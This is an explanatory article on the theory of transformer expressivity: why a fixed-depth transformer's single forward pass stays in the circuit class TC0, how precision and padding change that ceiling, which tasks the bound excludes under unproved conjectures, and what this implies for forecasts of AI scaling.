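# What proofs about transformer expressivity can tell forecasters about the limits of scaling

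## Transformers, complexity classes and capability forecasts

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind nearly all large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The theory of transformer expressivity is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies which functions such a network can compute with some setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its best-known results are upper bounds. Under fairly realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in a small complexity class, TC0. If some widely held conjectures are true, TC0 excludes even simple tasks such as tracking five cups through a long shuffle. Some researchers read these bounds as a forecast of what transformers will remain unable to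 do even with more data, parameters and computing power. How far that reading is justified depends on details of the network, the complexity classes and what a forecast needs to provide.

### The forward pass

A forward pass runs the input once through all of a model's layers and yields one output token. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the parts of a forward pass. The model first turns each of the n input tokens into a vector, a list of d numbers, by adding a vector for the token's identity to a vector for its position. Each layer then turns the n vectors it receives into n new ones in two steps.

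The first move is attention. The model multiplies the vector at position i by one matrix to get a "query" qᵢ, and the vector at every position j by two other matrices to get a "key" kⱼ and a "value" vⱼ. The score sᵢⱼ is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

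Position i then receives the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. If one score is much larger than the others, this average is close to a copy of a single value, and attention works as a lookup. If all the scores are equal, the average is the plain mean, which is enough for counting because the mean of a row of 0s and 1s is the fraction of 1s. A layer computes several such averages in parallel and adds the results to the vector already at position i. In models that generate text, the average for position i includes only position i and earlier positions.

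In the second step, the model applies a small network to each position separately, with the same weights at every position. The network multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by another matrix. The model then adds the result to the original vector. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to pick the next token.

What matters for the theory is the order in which all this happens. Every vector that leaves layer 7 depends only on vectors that left layer 6, so the hardware can compute all n of them at the same moment. This is a large part of why transformers train quickly on long texts. It also means that a result computed at one position in layer 7 is of no use to any other position until layer 8. In a model with 80 layers, the longest chain of stages in which each needs the outcome of the one before has 80 links,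 whether the input has 200 tokens or 200,000. A longer input adds positions that work in parallel and adds no stages. (When a model writes tokens before its answer and reads them back, each token brings a further pass, and the theorems for that case are very different.)

The five cups show how a fixed number of layers could become a limit. Someone lists n rearrangements of the cups, and the task is to give the final order. A person would apply them one at a time, in n dependent steps, and for n = 1,000 that is far more than 80 layers. Merging neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds for a thousand. The number of rounds still grows with the logarithm of n, while the number of layers stays fixed.

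### Circuits and the classes built from them

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the resources they need grow with the length n of the input. Each problem is an infinite family of questions, such as the cup question for every possible number of rearrangements, rather than for one list of twelve. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues explain in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* why the theory needs unbounded length. If length has a maximum, every problem is finite and a large enough table of stored answers would solve it, so many of the classes become identical. The resulting limits are therefore asymptotic. They hold from some length onward, and that length may be far beyond any input that people use.

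A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops that computes an output bit from input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time the circuit takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive. Since a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. "Polynomial size" means the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. Theorists usually also require uniformity, meaning that a simple program can write out the circuit for any n. Without that rule, the designer of the family could build answers into the circuits, and as Strobl and colleagues point out, even some undecidable problems would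 count as easy.

Circuits closely resemble transformers, with circuit depth corresponding to layers and gates that work in parallel corresponding to positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta say this is why circuits suit transformers better than the older Chomsky hierarchy does. That hierarchy ranks languages by the grammars that generate them and the automata that recognize them, so it fits machines that read one symbol at a time.

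Six classes matter for what follows, and each contains the ones above it in the table.

| Class | What it allows | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to AND and OR | Does a given name appear anywhere on a guest list? |
| TC0 | the same, plus gates that test whether a majority of their inputs are 1 | Did more than half of the voters say yes? |
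| NC1 | depth proportional to log n, polynomial size, gates with at most two inputs | Are five cups back in their starting order after a long series of rearrangements? |
| L | an ordinary computer whose working memory is proportional to log n | Is there a route between two stations on a railway where every line runs both ways? |
| NL | the same memory, on a machine that may guess and succeeds if some series of guesses works | Is there a route between two addresses in a town of one-way streets? |
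| P | an ordinary computer, with a number of steps polynomial in n | Does a conclusion follow from a list of facts and if–then rules? |

Checking a guest list for a name takes only a layer of gates to compare each entry with the name and one wide OR gate to combine the results. Counting votes requires computing majority, which has been proved impossible for any AC0 circuit family. With majority gates, constant-depth circuits can count votes, sort, and multiply and divide whole numbers.

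On a railway with a million stations, 20 bits are enough to record the current station. Logarithmic memory can hold a few such numbers, but not a list of the stations already visited. Omer Reingold proved in the 2000s that, surprisingly, this much memory is enough to determine whether a route exists between two stations, provided every track runs both ways. If some tracks are one-way, nobody knows how to do this in logarithmic memory without guessing each turn.

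### Complete problems and unproved separations

The classes form the chain AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P. Only the first inclusion is known to be strict, meaning that the larger class contains problems the smaller one lacks. Mathematicians believe the other inclusions are strict too, but haven't proved it for any of them. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC0 = P has not been ruled out.

Theorists study such gaps through complete problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a very weak procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the cup problem is complete for NC1, with translations that AC0 circuits can carry out. If TC0 circuits could solve the cup problem, combining them with the translation circuits would solve every problem in NC1 at constant depth, and the two classes would be equal. So if TC0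 and NC1 differ, TC0 circuits cannot solve the cup problem. Similarly, the railway route problem is complete for L, and reasoning with Horn clauses, a simple kind of if–then rule, is complete for P.

Completeness turns a general bound into statements about particular tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with log precision, meaning that the bits used to store each number grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, stays inside TC0. Since TC0 lies inside L, no problem that such a model solves in one pass is harder than the railway question. Horn-clause reasoning is complete for P, so the model cannot do it exactly on inputs of every length unless TC0 = P.

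That "unless" makes the exclusion a conditional bound, one that holds only if an unproved conjecture is true. Researchers believe the conjecture mostly because long searches for shallow circuits have failed, and because a shallow circuit for a single complete problem would give shallow circuits for every problem in its class. Proving it is hard because a proof has to rule out every possible circuit. Even a recent advance, in a paper that OpenAI released in November 2026, implies only that general circuits need slightly more than linear size to detect a repeated entry in a list. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) gives the bound as N(log N)^η for N input bits and some unspecified η above zero, and reports that two specialists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, describe this step as a long-standing barrier. Showing that a problem in P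 lies outside TC0 requires a lower bound larger than every polynomial, although only for circuits of constant depth.

Expert belief is good evidence, but it can be wrong, as it was in 2026 about the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time exponential in its number of variables, and researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. In October OpenAI and then Anthropic published proofs that it is false, which left those results without support. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) called the hypothesis "toast". The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. He recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he raised it to 96% in November, when the same two companies proved a related algebraic conjecture.

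None of this bears directly on TC0 ≠ NC1, which *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) still listed as a conjecture in October. Most theorists are very confident that it is true. A forecast that relies on a conditional bound also relies on this conjecture, and proofs and refutations now appear often enough that forecasters should check its status from time to time.

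### What a scaling law extrapolates

Forecasters of AI progress usually start from something quite different. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict larger ones. The common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of tokens in the training data. The loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that in fact came next. The other letters stand for constants that the fit supplies. In words, the loss consists of a floor, a part that shrinks as the model grows and a part that shrinks as the data grow. If α were 0.3, ten times the parameters would halve the middle term and leave the rest as it was.

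The floor E is the loss that remains in the fit as model size and data grow without limit. Much of it comes from the unpredictability of text. But if the architecture could not represent some pattern in text, E would also include the loss from missing that pattern, and the fit cannot separate the two.

A forecaster wants to know which tasks a system will do, by when, and at what cost per run. Loss is a poor guide to that, because it averages over everything people write. Suppose that one token in a million depends on the final order of five shuffled cups. There are 120 possible orders, so a model that gives each order equal probability has a loss of ln 120, about 4.8, on each such token, while a model that tracks the cups has a loss near zero. Their average losses differ by about 0.000005, which is too little to see in a scaling curve, even though only one of them can do the task.

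A theorem about the architecture is therefore appealing, because it concerns definite tasks and covers every setting of the weights. It holds for any training set, budget or training method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves drew the connection to forecasting. They argue that transformers fall in TC0 because their design is so parallel, and that the same parallelism makes training at massive scale feasible. If so, any equally parallel architecture will probably face similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff and describe it as "a potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm". *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies a similar idea to practical work such as sequential decision-making, where each step depends on the last.

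Merrill and Sabharwal offered the tradeoff as speculation. They also suggested, without evidence, that the restriction might instead help by narrowing what training has to search through. They left open whether the kinds of reasoning that matter for language models fall outside the bound. This is a large gap for forecasters, because a theorem doesn't provide dates, prices or an estimate of how much real work contains a task that the bound excludes.

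### Four claims in one sentence

"Transformers cannot follow the cups" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

It could mean that, for a given number of layers, every possible setting of the weights gives wrong answers on some inputs. This is a claim about expressivity, and only a proof can establish it. For the cups, the proof assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1.

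A transformer can also fail at a task because training does not find suitable weights, even though they exist. This is a failure of learnability. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Strobl and colleagues describe a hand-built transformer that computes parity, but the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on the task could not fit even their training data. Some theories of expressivity class parity as hard, including those that let each attention head look at only one position. Altabaa and colleagues nevertheless take the failure on training data as a sign that the obstacle is optimization, the search for good weights, rather than the limits those theories describe. If so, a better training method might fix it.

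A model may also be right up to some length and wrong beyond it. It might track 50 rearrangements perfectly and fail at 500 because it learned a shortcut that works only on inputs like those in its training data. Researchers use the term length generalization for the ability to stay accurate on inputs longer than those seen in training. Either of the other explanations could also account for a failure at longer lengths, so falling accuracy alone does not show that a circuit bound is the cause. Altabaa and colleagues found that length generalization depends heavily on how the model encodes positions, and that different tasks call for different encodings.

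A deployed system seldom has to answer in one pass. It can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, or write a ten-line program and run it. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their setup excludes models that read back their own output. With enough written steps, the theoretical limit rises from TC0 to P, so a product may reliably do what its underlying network provably cannot do in a single pass. Forecasters still have to estimate how many tokens the extra steps take, what those tokens cost, and how often the model makes mistakes along the way.

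## Why a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved their bound for a single forward pass. Suppose a transformer has d layers and stores every intermediate result, including the whole vector at a position, in at most c log n bits, where n is the length of the input and c is any constant. Then for each n there is a circuit of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates that gives the same output as the transformer on every input of that length. The number of gates grows no faster than some power of n, and the depth is

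3 + (9 + 2a)d

where a is the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers. It turns out that a does not grow with n. The depth is therefore the same for every input length, which puts the problem in TC0. Later papers such as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) start from this theorem as an established fact.

To prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0, Merrill and Sabharwal replace each of its calculations with a circuit. Most of these calculations involve only a few short numbers, so a lookup table is enough.

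### Lookup tables for short calculations

A calculation on c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can implement it as a lookup table. NOT gates invert the input bits. Each possible input has its own AND gate, which outputs 1 only when that input arrives. Each bit of the answer has an OR gate, connected to the AND gates of all the inputs for which that bit should be 1. The circuit is three gates deep whatever the calculation is. For n = 1,000 and a 20-bit input, it has about a million AND gates, or n².

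One layer of the transformer then becomes a sequence of five circuits. All positions and attention heads (the separate averages that a layer computes) go through this sequence in parallel.

| Calculation for position i | What it reads | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| exp(sᵢⱼ) for every position j | two vectors | 3 |
| the sum of these n values | n numbers | a |
| each value divided by the sum, times the vector at j | three short values | 3 |
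| the sum of the n results | n numbers | a |
| the new vector at i, from the heads' averages and the old vector | a fixed number of short values | 3 |

The depths add up to 9 + 2a. The extra 3 in the formula is the depth of the lookup table that turns each token and its position into the first vector. AC0 circuits can't multiply two n-bit numbers, but the numbers here have only about log n bits, so lookup tables can handle even multiplication and division.

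### Sums over all positions

The two sums read all n positions at once, so a table for them would need exponentially many rows, one for every possible input text. The circuit uses majority gates instead. With some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate can test whether at least k of n bits are 1, for any k. If there is one such gate for each k from 1 to n, the number of gates that output 1 is the number of 1s in the input.

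To add n binary numbers, a circuit counts the 1s in every column in this way, all at the same time. Each count is about log n bits long, so regrouping the bits of the counts gives about log n numbers with the same total as the original n. A few more layers of gates can add those.

Transformers use floating-point numbers, which have the form m × 2^e, where m is a short integer and e is an exponent. To add n of them, the circuit first rescales them to a common exponent, so that they become ordinary integers. It then adds the integers exactly and rounds the total back to a floating-point number. Log precision limits the exponent to about log n bits, so the rescaled integers have only polynomially many bits. With an n-bit exponent, they could be 2^n bits long, too long for any circuit of polynomial size.

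Connecting each layer's circuit to the next adds their depths, so a model with 80 layers has a total depth of 723 + 160a.

The argument works whatever the tables contain, so the theorem holds for every setting of the weights. It would still hold if designers replaced softmax, or the small network at each position, with another function of equally short numbers. But this generality makes the circuits enormous. In a model that keeps 10,000 16-bit numbers at each position, a table that takes one vector as its input would have 2^160,000 rows. Tables of this size are consistent with the theorem because it limits only how fast the circuits grow with n.

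The theorem also includes a uniformity condition, which requires that a program given n can write out the whole circuit using memory proportional to log n. The circuits are so repetitive that the program can loop over layers, positions and table rows, storing little more than the loop counters. Merrill and Sabharwal give all circuits of the same kind the same size, so the program can calculate where each wire should lead. The program also has to calculate the table entries, so this part of the proof assumes that the model's own functions need little memory, which is true of ordinary arithmetic. The uniformity condition lets theorists compare the bound directly with classes such as L and P.

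### How attention and precision move the ceiling

Some early papers showed that transformers can carry out any computation if their numbers have unlimited precision. But Michael Hahn in 2020, and Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank in 2022, found strong limits for hard attention, in which each head copies the value at a single position. Transformers with this kind of attention stay inside AC0.

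Also in 2022, Merrill, Sabharwal and Noah Smith studied transformers whose heads average over all the positions that tie for the highest score. These models can compute majority, which takes them out of AC0, but the three showed that non-uniform TC0 circuits can simulate them. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem extended this result to softmax attention and uniform circuits. According to Strobl and colleagues, the pair soon met a stricter uniformity condition, in which a program can answer any question about a single gate in time proportional to log n.

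The theorem keeps a transformer's numbers short, so higher precision might still have taken transformers outside TC0. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) largely ruled this out by extending the proof to numbers whose bit length grows as any power of n. Exponents can then be so large that rescaling everything to integers no longer works. Chiang's circuit instead sorts the n terms of a sum into blocks with similar exponents and adds each block exactly. The block with the largest total determines the rounded sum, except that the sign of the next block may decide which way a tie rounds. The circuit computes exponentials and square roots from the first terms of their Taylor series.

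Chiang also proved that softmax transformers that calculate with exact real numbers stay in TC0, provided that the final score is at least 2^(−q(n)) away from the yes/no threshold, for some polynomial q. Chiang acknowledges that no practical computer works with such precision, but the result shows that using longer numbers alone does not take a forward pass outside TC0.

Reducing the precision or restricting attention changes the class. The first three rows of the table follow Kolaitis and Sengupta, and the last follows Chiang.

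| Attention | Bits per number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| each head copies one position | any number | AC0 |
| averages | constant | AC0 |
| averages | proportional to log n | TC0 |
| averages, with softmax weights | any power of n | TC0 |

Hard attention stays in AC0 even with unlimited precision because it never adds values across positions. After a layer with H heads, the vector at a position depends only on its old value and on H vectors copied from the positions the heads select. If N vectors were possible before the layer, at most N^(H+1) are possible after it. Over a fixed number of layers, the count stays polynomial in the input length n, so lookup tables can handle every step, and finding the highest of n scores takes only comparisons.

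A model with constant precision can average but cannot count. In an even average over n positions, each weight is 1/n. If numbers have eight bits after the binary point, the smallest positive number is 1/256, so every weight rounds to zero when n is above 512.

Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, so strictly speaking their upper bound is AC0 as n grows without limit. But 16 bits are enough to count to 65,535, and at the lengths people use, log precision is often the better description. It gives each position enough bits to refer to any other position, but not enough to store the whole input in one vector. Kolaitis and Sengupta also consider constant precision less informative, because it puts so many transformer variants into the same class.

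### Below the ceiling, and up to it with padding

TC0 is an upper limit on what an ordinary transformer can compute, and the transformer probably can't solve every problem in it. Altabaa and colleagues call bounds of this kind loose. The theorem doesn't rule out problems in TC0, but it doesn't show that a transformer can solve them either.

Size is probably what keeps fixed-depth transformers from solving every problem in TC0. A TC0 circuit for inputs of length n may have n¹⁰ gates, while attention compares only n² pairs of positions in each layer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that size is a limit for constant-precision transformers. Circuits whose size is a single fixed power of n can simulate all such transformers, but some problems in AC0, a subclass of TC0, need larger circuits. These transformers therefore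 can't solve every problem in AC0, at least when neither they nor the circuits have to be uniform.

Nobody has proved the equivalent for log precision and TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) states it as a conjecture. A proof along the same lines would need a problem in TC0 that requires very large circuits, but the best known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are only slightly more than linear in n, while simulating attention already takes about n² wires.

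Padding tokens carry no content, but they add positions, which give a transformer the extra space it needs to simulate a circuit. London and Kanade use each padding token to represent one gate or one wire, and use the position vectors to record how the wires are connected. Two transformer layers simulate each circuit layer. In the first, each wire token copies the value of the gate where the wire starts. In the second, each gate token averages the values of its incoming wires and compares the result with a threshold. With polynomially many padding tokens, constant-precision transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0, and log-precision transformers solve exactly those in TC0.

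Merrill and Sabharwal had already used a similar construction to build a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the prompt describes the circuit.

In London and Kanade's construction, the weights and position vectors may change with the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, obtained all of TC0 with one set of weights for all lengths. They relied on an older theorem that the problems in TC0 are those definable in logic with quantifiers such as "for most pairs of positions".

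If a formula has two variables, n² padding tokens are enough, one for each pair of positions. The token for the pair (3, 7) stores whether some part of the formula is true of positions 3 and 7. To check whether that part is true for position 3 together with at least one other position, the token attends to all tokens whose pair begins with 3 and averages their stored values. This average is the fraction of those pairs for which the part is true, so the check succeeds if it is above zero. Quantifiers over most pairs work similarly, but the average is over all pairs and the threshold is one half. Each further step in the formula takes one more layer, and the formula has the same number of steps for every n.

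Padding tokens, like any extra positions, add parallel work but no sequential stages. The containment proof still applies if the number of padding tokens is polynomial in n, because the circuit's size then also stays polynomial in n. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, a padded model still cannot follow the five cups through an arbitrarily long shuffle.

London and Kanade also prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that padding cannot substitute for layers. At constant precision, whatever the number of layers, padded transformers can solve more problems with some larger number. The proof uses Johan Håstad's 1986 result that polynomial-size AC0 circuits gain power with each extra level of depth.

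A polynomial number of padding tokens can also be very large. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million padding tokens and n³ is a billion. London and Kanade point out that useful amounts of padding may exceed the input length by orders of magnitude, and that models need special training to benefit from it at all.

### Which design choices matter

Many of these theorems assume a particular kind of attention, width or precision, so a reader may wonder whether a small change in the model would overturn them. For padded transformers with a fixed number of layers, Svete and colleagues found that most such changes make no difference. They define a model's volume as its width (how many numbers it keeps at each position) times its precision (how many bits each number has). If the volume grows at least in proportion to log n, which is what a model needs to tell n positions apart, only the precision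 matters:

- With constant precision, the models solve exactly the problems in AC0, even if the width grows as a power of n.
- With precision that grows at least as fast as log n, they solve exactly those in TC0, even if the width stays constant.

Softmax attention and averaging over tied positions give the same classes. Precision beyond log n adds nothing.

Two models with the same volume can differ in power. If each position has 20 bits, a model could use them for 20 one-bit numbers or for one 20-bit number. Attention averages each number separately, and a one-bit number cannot hold a count, while a 20-bit number can hold a count of up to about a million. Precision can thus make up for a lack of width, but not the reverse. When the volume grows more slowly than log n, the familiar circuit classes no longer match what the models can compute, and their exact power is unknown.

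The finding is relevant to quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. London and Kanade conclude that reducing both the weights and the intermediate values to constant precision lowers the upper bound to AC0. If only the weights are reduced, padded models can still compute everything in TC0, as long as the small network at each position can apply exact thresholds.

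All of these results depend on assumptions about arithmetic. Svete and colleagues use fixed-point numbers and round after every operation, and they warn that their upper bounds may not carry over to floating-point numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal, like Chiang, use floating-point numbers but assume that the model adds all n terms exactly and rounds once at the end. Real hardware usually rounds along the way, so the order of the additions can change the result. Overflow also matters, and London and Kanade assume that a number that grows too large stays at the maximum. If it wrapped around to the bottom of the range, constant-precision models could do modular counting, which is beyond AC0.

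### The parallelism tradeoff

The parallelism tradeoff is the idea that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will face similar limits, which goes further than the theorem. Merrill and Sabharwal base it on a common reading of TC0 as the set of problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in constant time. This reading explains why a design with a fixed number of parallel stages falls within TC0. They did not prove that the same limits extend to every model that people can train at massive scale.

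Whether an architecture "as parallel as the transformer" provably stays inside TC0 depends on what that phrase means. If it means a fixed number of stages, each of which a TC0 circuit can carry out, then the architecture stays inside TC0, because stacking a fixed number of TC0 circuits gives another TC0 circuit. But large-scale training doesn't strictly require a fixed number of stages. If the number grows with log n, where n is the number of tokens, it is still only about 20 for a million tokens.

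*Rational Transductors* (2026) describes a transformer variant with an extra memory that it updates at each token by a linear rule. The updates give the same result however they are grouped, so the hardware can merge them in pairs, which takes about log n rounds for n tokens. The memory puts the model in a class between NC1 and L, so it can solve problems that TC0 circuits can't if TC0 ≠ NC1.

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper on padding also suggests a more gradual tradeoff. It covers padded transformers that repeat a block of layers, with the number of repetitions growing as a power of log n. Taken over all such powers, these models can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers with polynomially many processors can solve in time that grows as a power of log n. Most theorists believe NC is smaller than P. If they are right, highly parallel designs do have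 a limit in a single pass, but it is well above TC0, and a modest number of repetitions is enough to go beyond what an ordinary transformer can do.

Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest that the limit might help learning. The containment proof cannot settle this, because it applies to every setting of the weights, and learning depends on which setting training finds.

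## Which tasks the bound excludes, and on what assumptions

In one forward pass, a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC0. Proving that a problem lies outside TC0 is hard, so for almost every task people might want a language model to do, the exclusion depends on a conjecture. The last six rows of the table are Merrill and Sabharwal's list.

| Task | Complete for | What the exclusion assumes |
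|---|---|---|
| Find the final order of five objects after n rearrangements | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Find the value of a Boolean formula | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Is there a route, if every link runs both ways? | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Is there a route, if links can be one-way? | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Solve linear equations in unknowns that may not be negative | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Does this grammar generate this string? | P | TC0 ≠ P |
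| Does a conclusion follow from these if–then rules? | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Can some choice of true and false satisfy this formula? | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Can some sequence of the available actions reach the goal? | PSPACE | nothing unproved |
| Compute the permanent of a matrix | #P | nothing unproved |

The classes grow from NC1 to NP, so TC0 ≠ NC1 would imply all the other conjectures in the table. Excluding the easiest tasks therefore requires the strongest assumption. If someone found TC0 circuits for the five-object task, the bound would no longer exclude the tasks in the first two rows, but it might still exclude the one with if–then rules.

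Merrill and Sabharwal assume L ≠ P for their results on equations and grammars. The argument needs only TC0 ≠ P, which follows from L ≠ P because TC0 lies inside L. They describe the equation task as finding x such that Ax = b, but the P-complete version also requires that no unknown be negative. Without that condition the task is easier, and circuits of depth about log² n can solve it.

The assumption that TC0 ≠ L is still enough to exclude the easier version, because equations can express the railway question. Each track has an unknown current, and the equations require that one unit enters at the first station, one unit leaves at the second, and none builds up anywhere else. They have a solution exactly when a route exists.

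The grammar task is P-complete when the input includes both the grammar and the string, and the grammar may contain rules that replace a symbol with nothing. For a single fixed grammar, the problem can be much easier. For example, TC0 circuits can check whether brackets match.

The exclusions in the last two rows don't depend on a conjecture. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and theorists proved long ago that some of them can't be solved with logarithmic memory. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products, one for each way to pick one entry from every row and column. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that computing it is outside TC0 under the strict uniformity condition that Chiang's theorem meets. But experts don't expect any computer to solve either kind of problem efficiently in general, and a plan that reaches the goal may need exponentially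 many actions. We therefore learn little about transformers in particular from these exclusions.

### The five-object task and Barrington's theorem

The input to the five-object task is a list of n rearrangements, each chosen from the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The answer is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying the whole list in order. Mathematicians call this the word problem of the symmetric group S5. In its yes/no version, the question is whether the objects end up where they started.

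Suppose the cups A, B, C, D and E stand in positions 1 to 5. Let s swap the cups in positions 1 and 2, and let r move the cup in position 1 to the end and shift the others one place to the left. The list s, r, s gives

ABCDE → BACDE → ACDEB → CADEB

while the list s, s, r gives

ABCDE → BACDE → ABCDE → BCDEA

Both lists contain s twice and r once but give different results, so counting how often each rearrangement occurs is not enough. Counting would be enough if every entry were r, because applying r five times restores the starting order and only the remainder of n divided by 5 matters. TC0 circuits can compute that remainder.

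David Barrington's theorem shows that mixed lists can encode any computation in NC1. His proof translates a Boolean formula into a list of rearrangements, where each entry depends on one input bit. If the formula is false, the list leaves every cup in place. If it is true, the list moves all five cups one step around a single loop. The translation works from the smallest parts of the formula upwards:

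- For a single variable x, the list has one entry, which moves the cups around the loop if x is 1 and does nothing if x is 0.
- For NOT F, take the list for F and add one backward step around the loop. If F is true, the two moves cancel. If F is false, only the backward step remains, and that is also a single loop.
- For F AND G, build the list for F with a loop α and the list for G with a different loop β. Then do F's list, do G's list, undo F's list and undo G's list. If F is false, its two parts do nothing and G's two parts cancel. The same happens the other way round if G is false.

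If F and G are both true, the combined effect is to apply α, apply β, undo α and then undo β. The order of rearrangements matters, so these four moves need not cancel out as adding 3, adding 5, subtracting 3 and subtracting 5 would. Let α send the cups along 1→2→3→4→5→1 and β along 1→3→5→4→2→1. Together, the four moves send them along 1→3→2→5→4→1, which is again a single loop, so the construction can continue at the next level. OR needs no separate rule because it can be built from NOT and AND.

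Each AND makes the list at most four times as long as the longer of its two parts. A formula of depth c log₂ n therefore needs about 4^(c log₂ n) = n^(2c) entries, which is polynomial in n. Every problem in NC1 has formulas of logarithmic depth, so a constant-depth circuit for the cups would give one for each of these problems.

The construction needs at least five objects. With four, nesting the "do, do, undo, undo" pattern a few levels deep always returns every object to where it started, and TC0 circuits can track four cups through a shuffle of any length.

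Formula evaluation is equally hard, and it resembles some practical tasks more closely. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) considers tutoring software that estimates which concepts a student has mastered. In its model, a student masters a concept after mastering most of its prerequisites, which have prerequisites of their own. Working out whether the student has mastered the top concept means evaluating a tree of majority gates. Liu and colleagues prove that this task is in NC1, and note that proving it lies outside TC0 would be a major advance in circuit theory.

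### How secure the conjecture is

TC0 ≠ NC1 still appears to be open as of early December 2026. It was open in August, when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey, and the major results since then concern other questions.

The closest in subject is VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic conjecture that Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November. It is a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits whose gates add and multiply numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's paper shows that such circuits need at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) gates to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Aaronson gives the exponent in OpenAI's version as 5/4 instead of 4/3.

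A Boolean circuit can also inspect the individual bits of a number, so these lower bounds don't automatically apply to Boolean circuits. OpenAI proved that arithmetic circuits for matrix multiplication need at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, but as Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out, nobody has proved that bound for Boolean circuits. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the cup problem, because it would not separate TC0 from NC1. It would remove the assumption from the row on satisfying a formula, since TC0 lies inside P.

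Besides the exponential time hypothesis, two other hardness assumptions failed in October 2026, both about problems much easier than 3-SAT. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. Textbook algorithms take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and researchers widely assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 5 October 2026) presented algorithms, first obtained by Anthropic, that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

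Both improvements come from a faster way to compute selected entries in the product of two thin matrices. Researchers had already shown how to translate many other problems into this one, so the faster method also disproved several related hypotheses.

The exponents change very little. For a million integers, n^0.0008 is about 1.011, so the new 3SUM algorithm would save roughly 1% of the steps even with no extra overhead. To halve the number of steps, n would have to be about 10^376. For shortest paths in a network of a million points, the saving would be about 0.7%.

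These refutations do not affect the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1, because the hypotheses were about the exact running time of problems already known to be in P. TC0 circuits may have any polynomial number of gates, so the difference between n² and n^1.9992 does not affect whether a problem is in TC0. 3SUM is in TC0 either way, because a circuit with about n³ small parts can test every triple at once.

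The refutations do bear on how far to trust expert belief. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old note on why he had believed the failed hypotheses. His main evidence was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. He found the case for P ≠ NP more compelling because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. He knew of no comparable theorem for 3SUM, only 15 to 20 problems of equivalent difficulty. He now suggests retreating to weaker conjectures, such as that no 3SUM algorithm improves on n^1.5.

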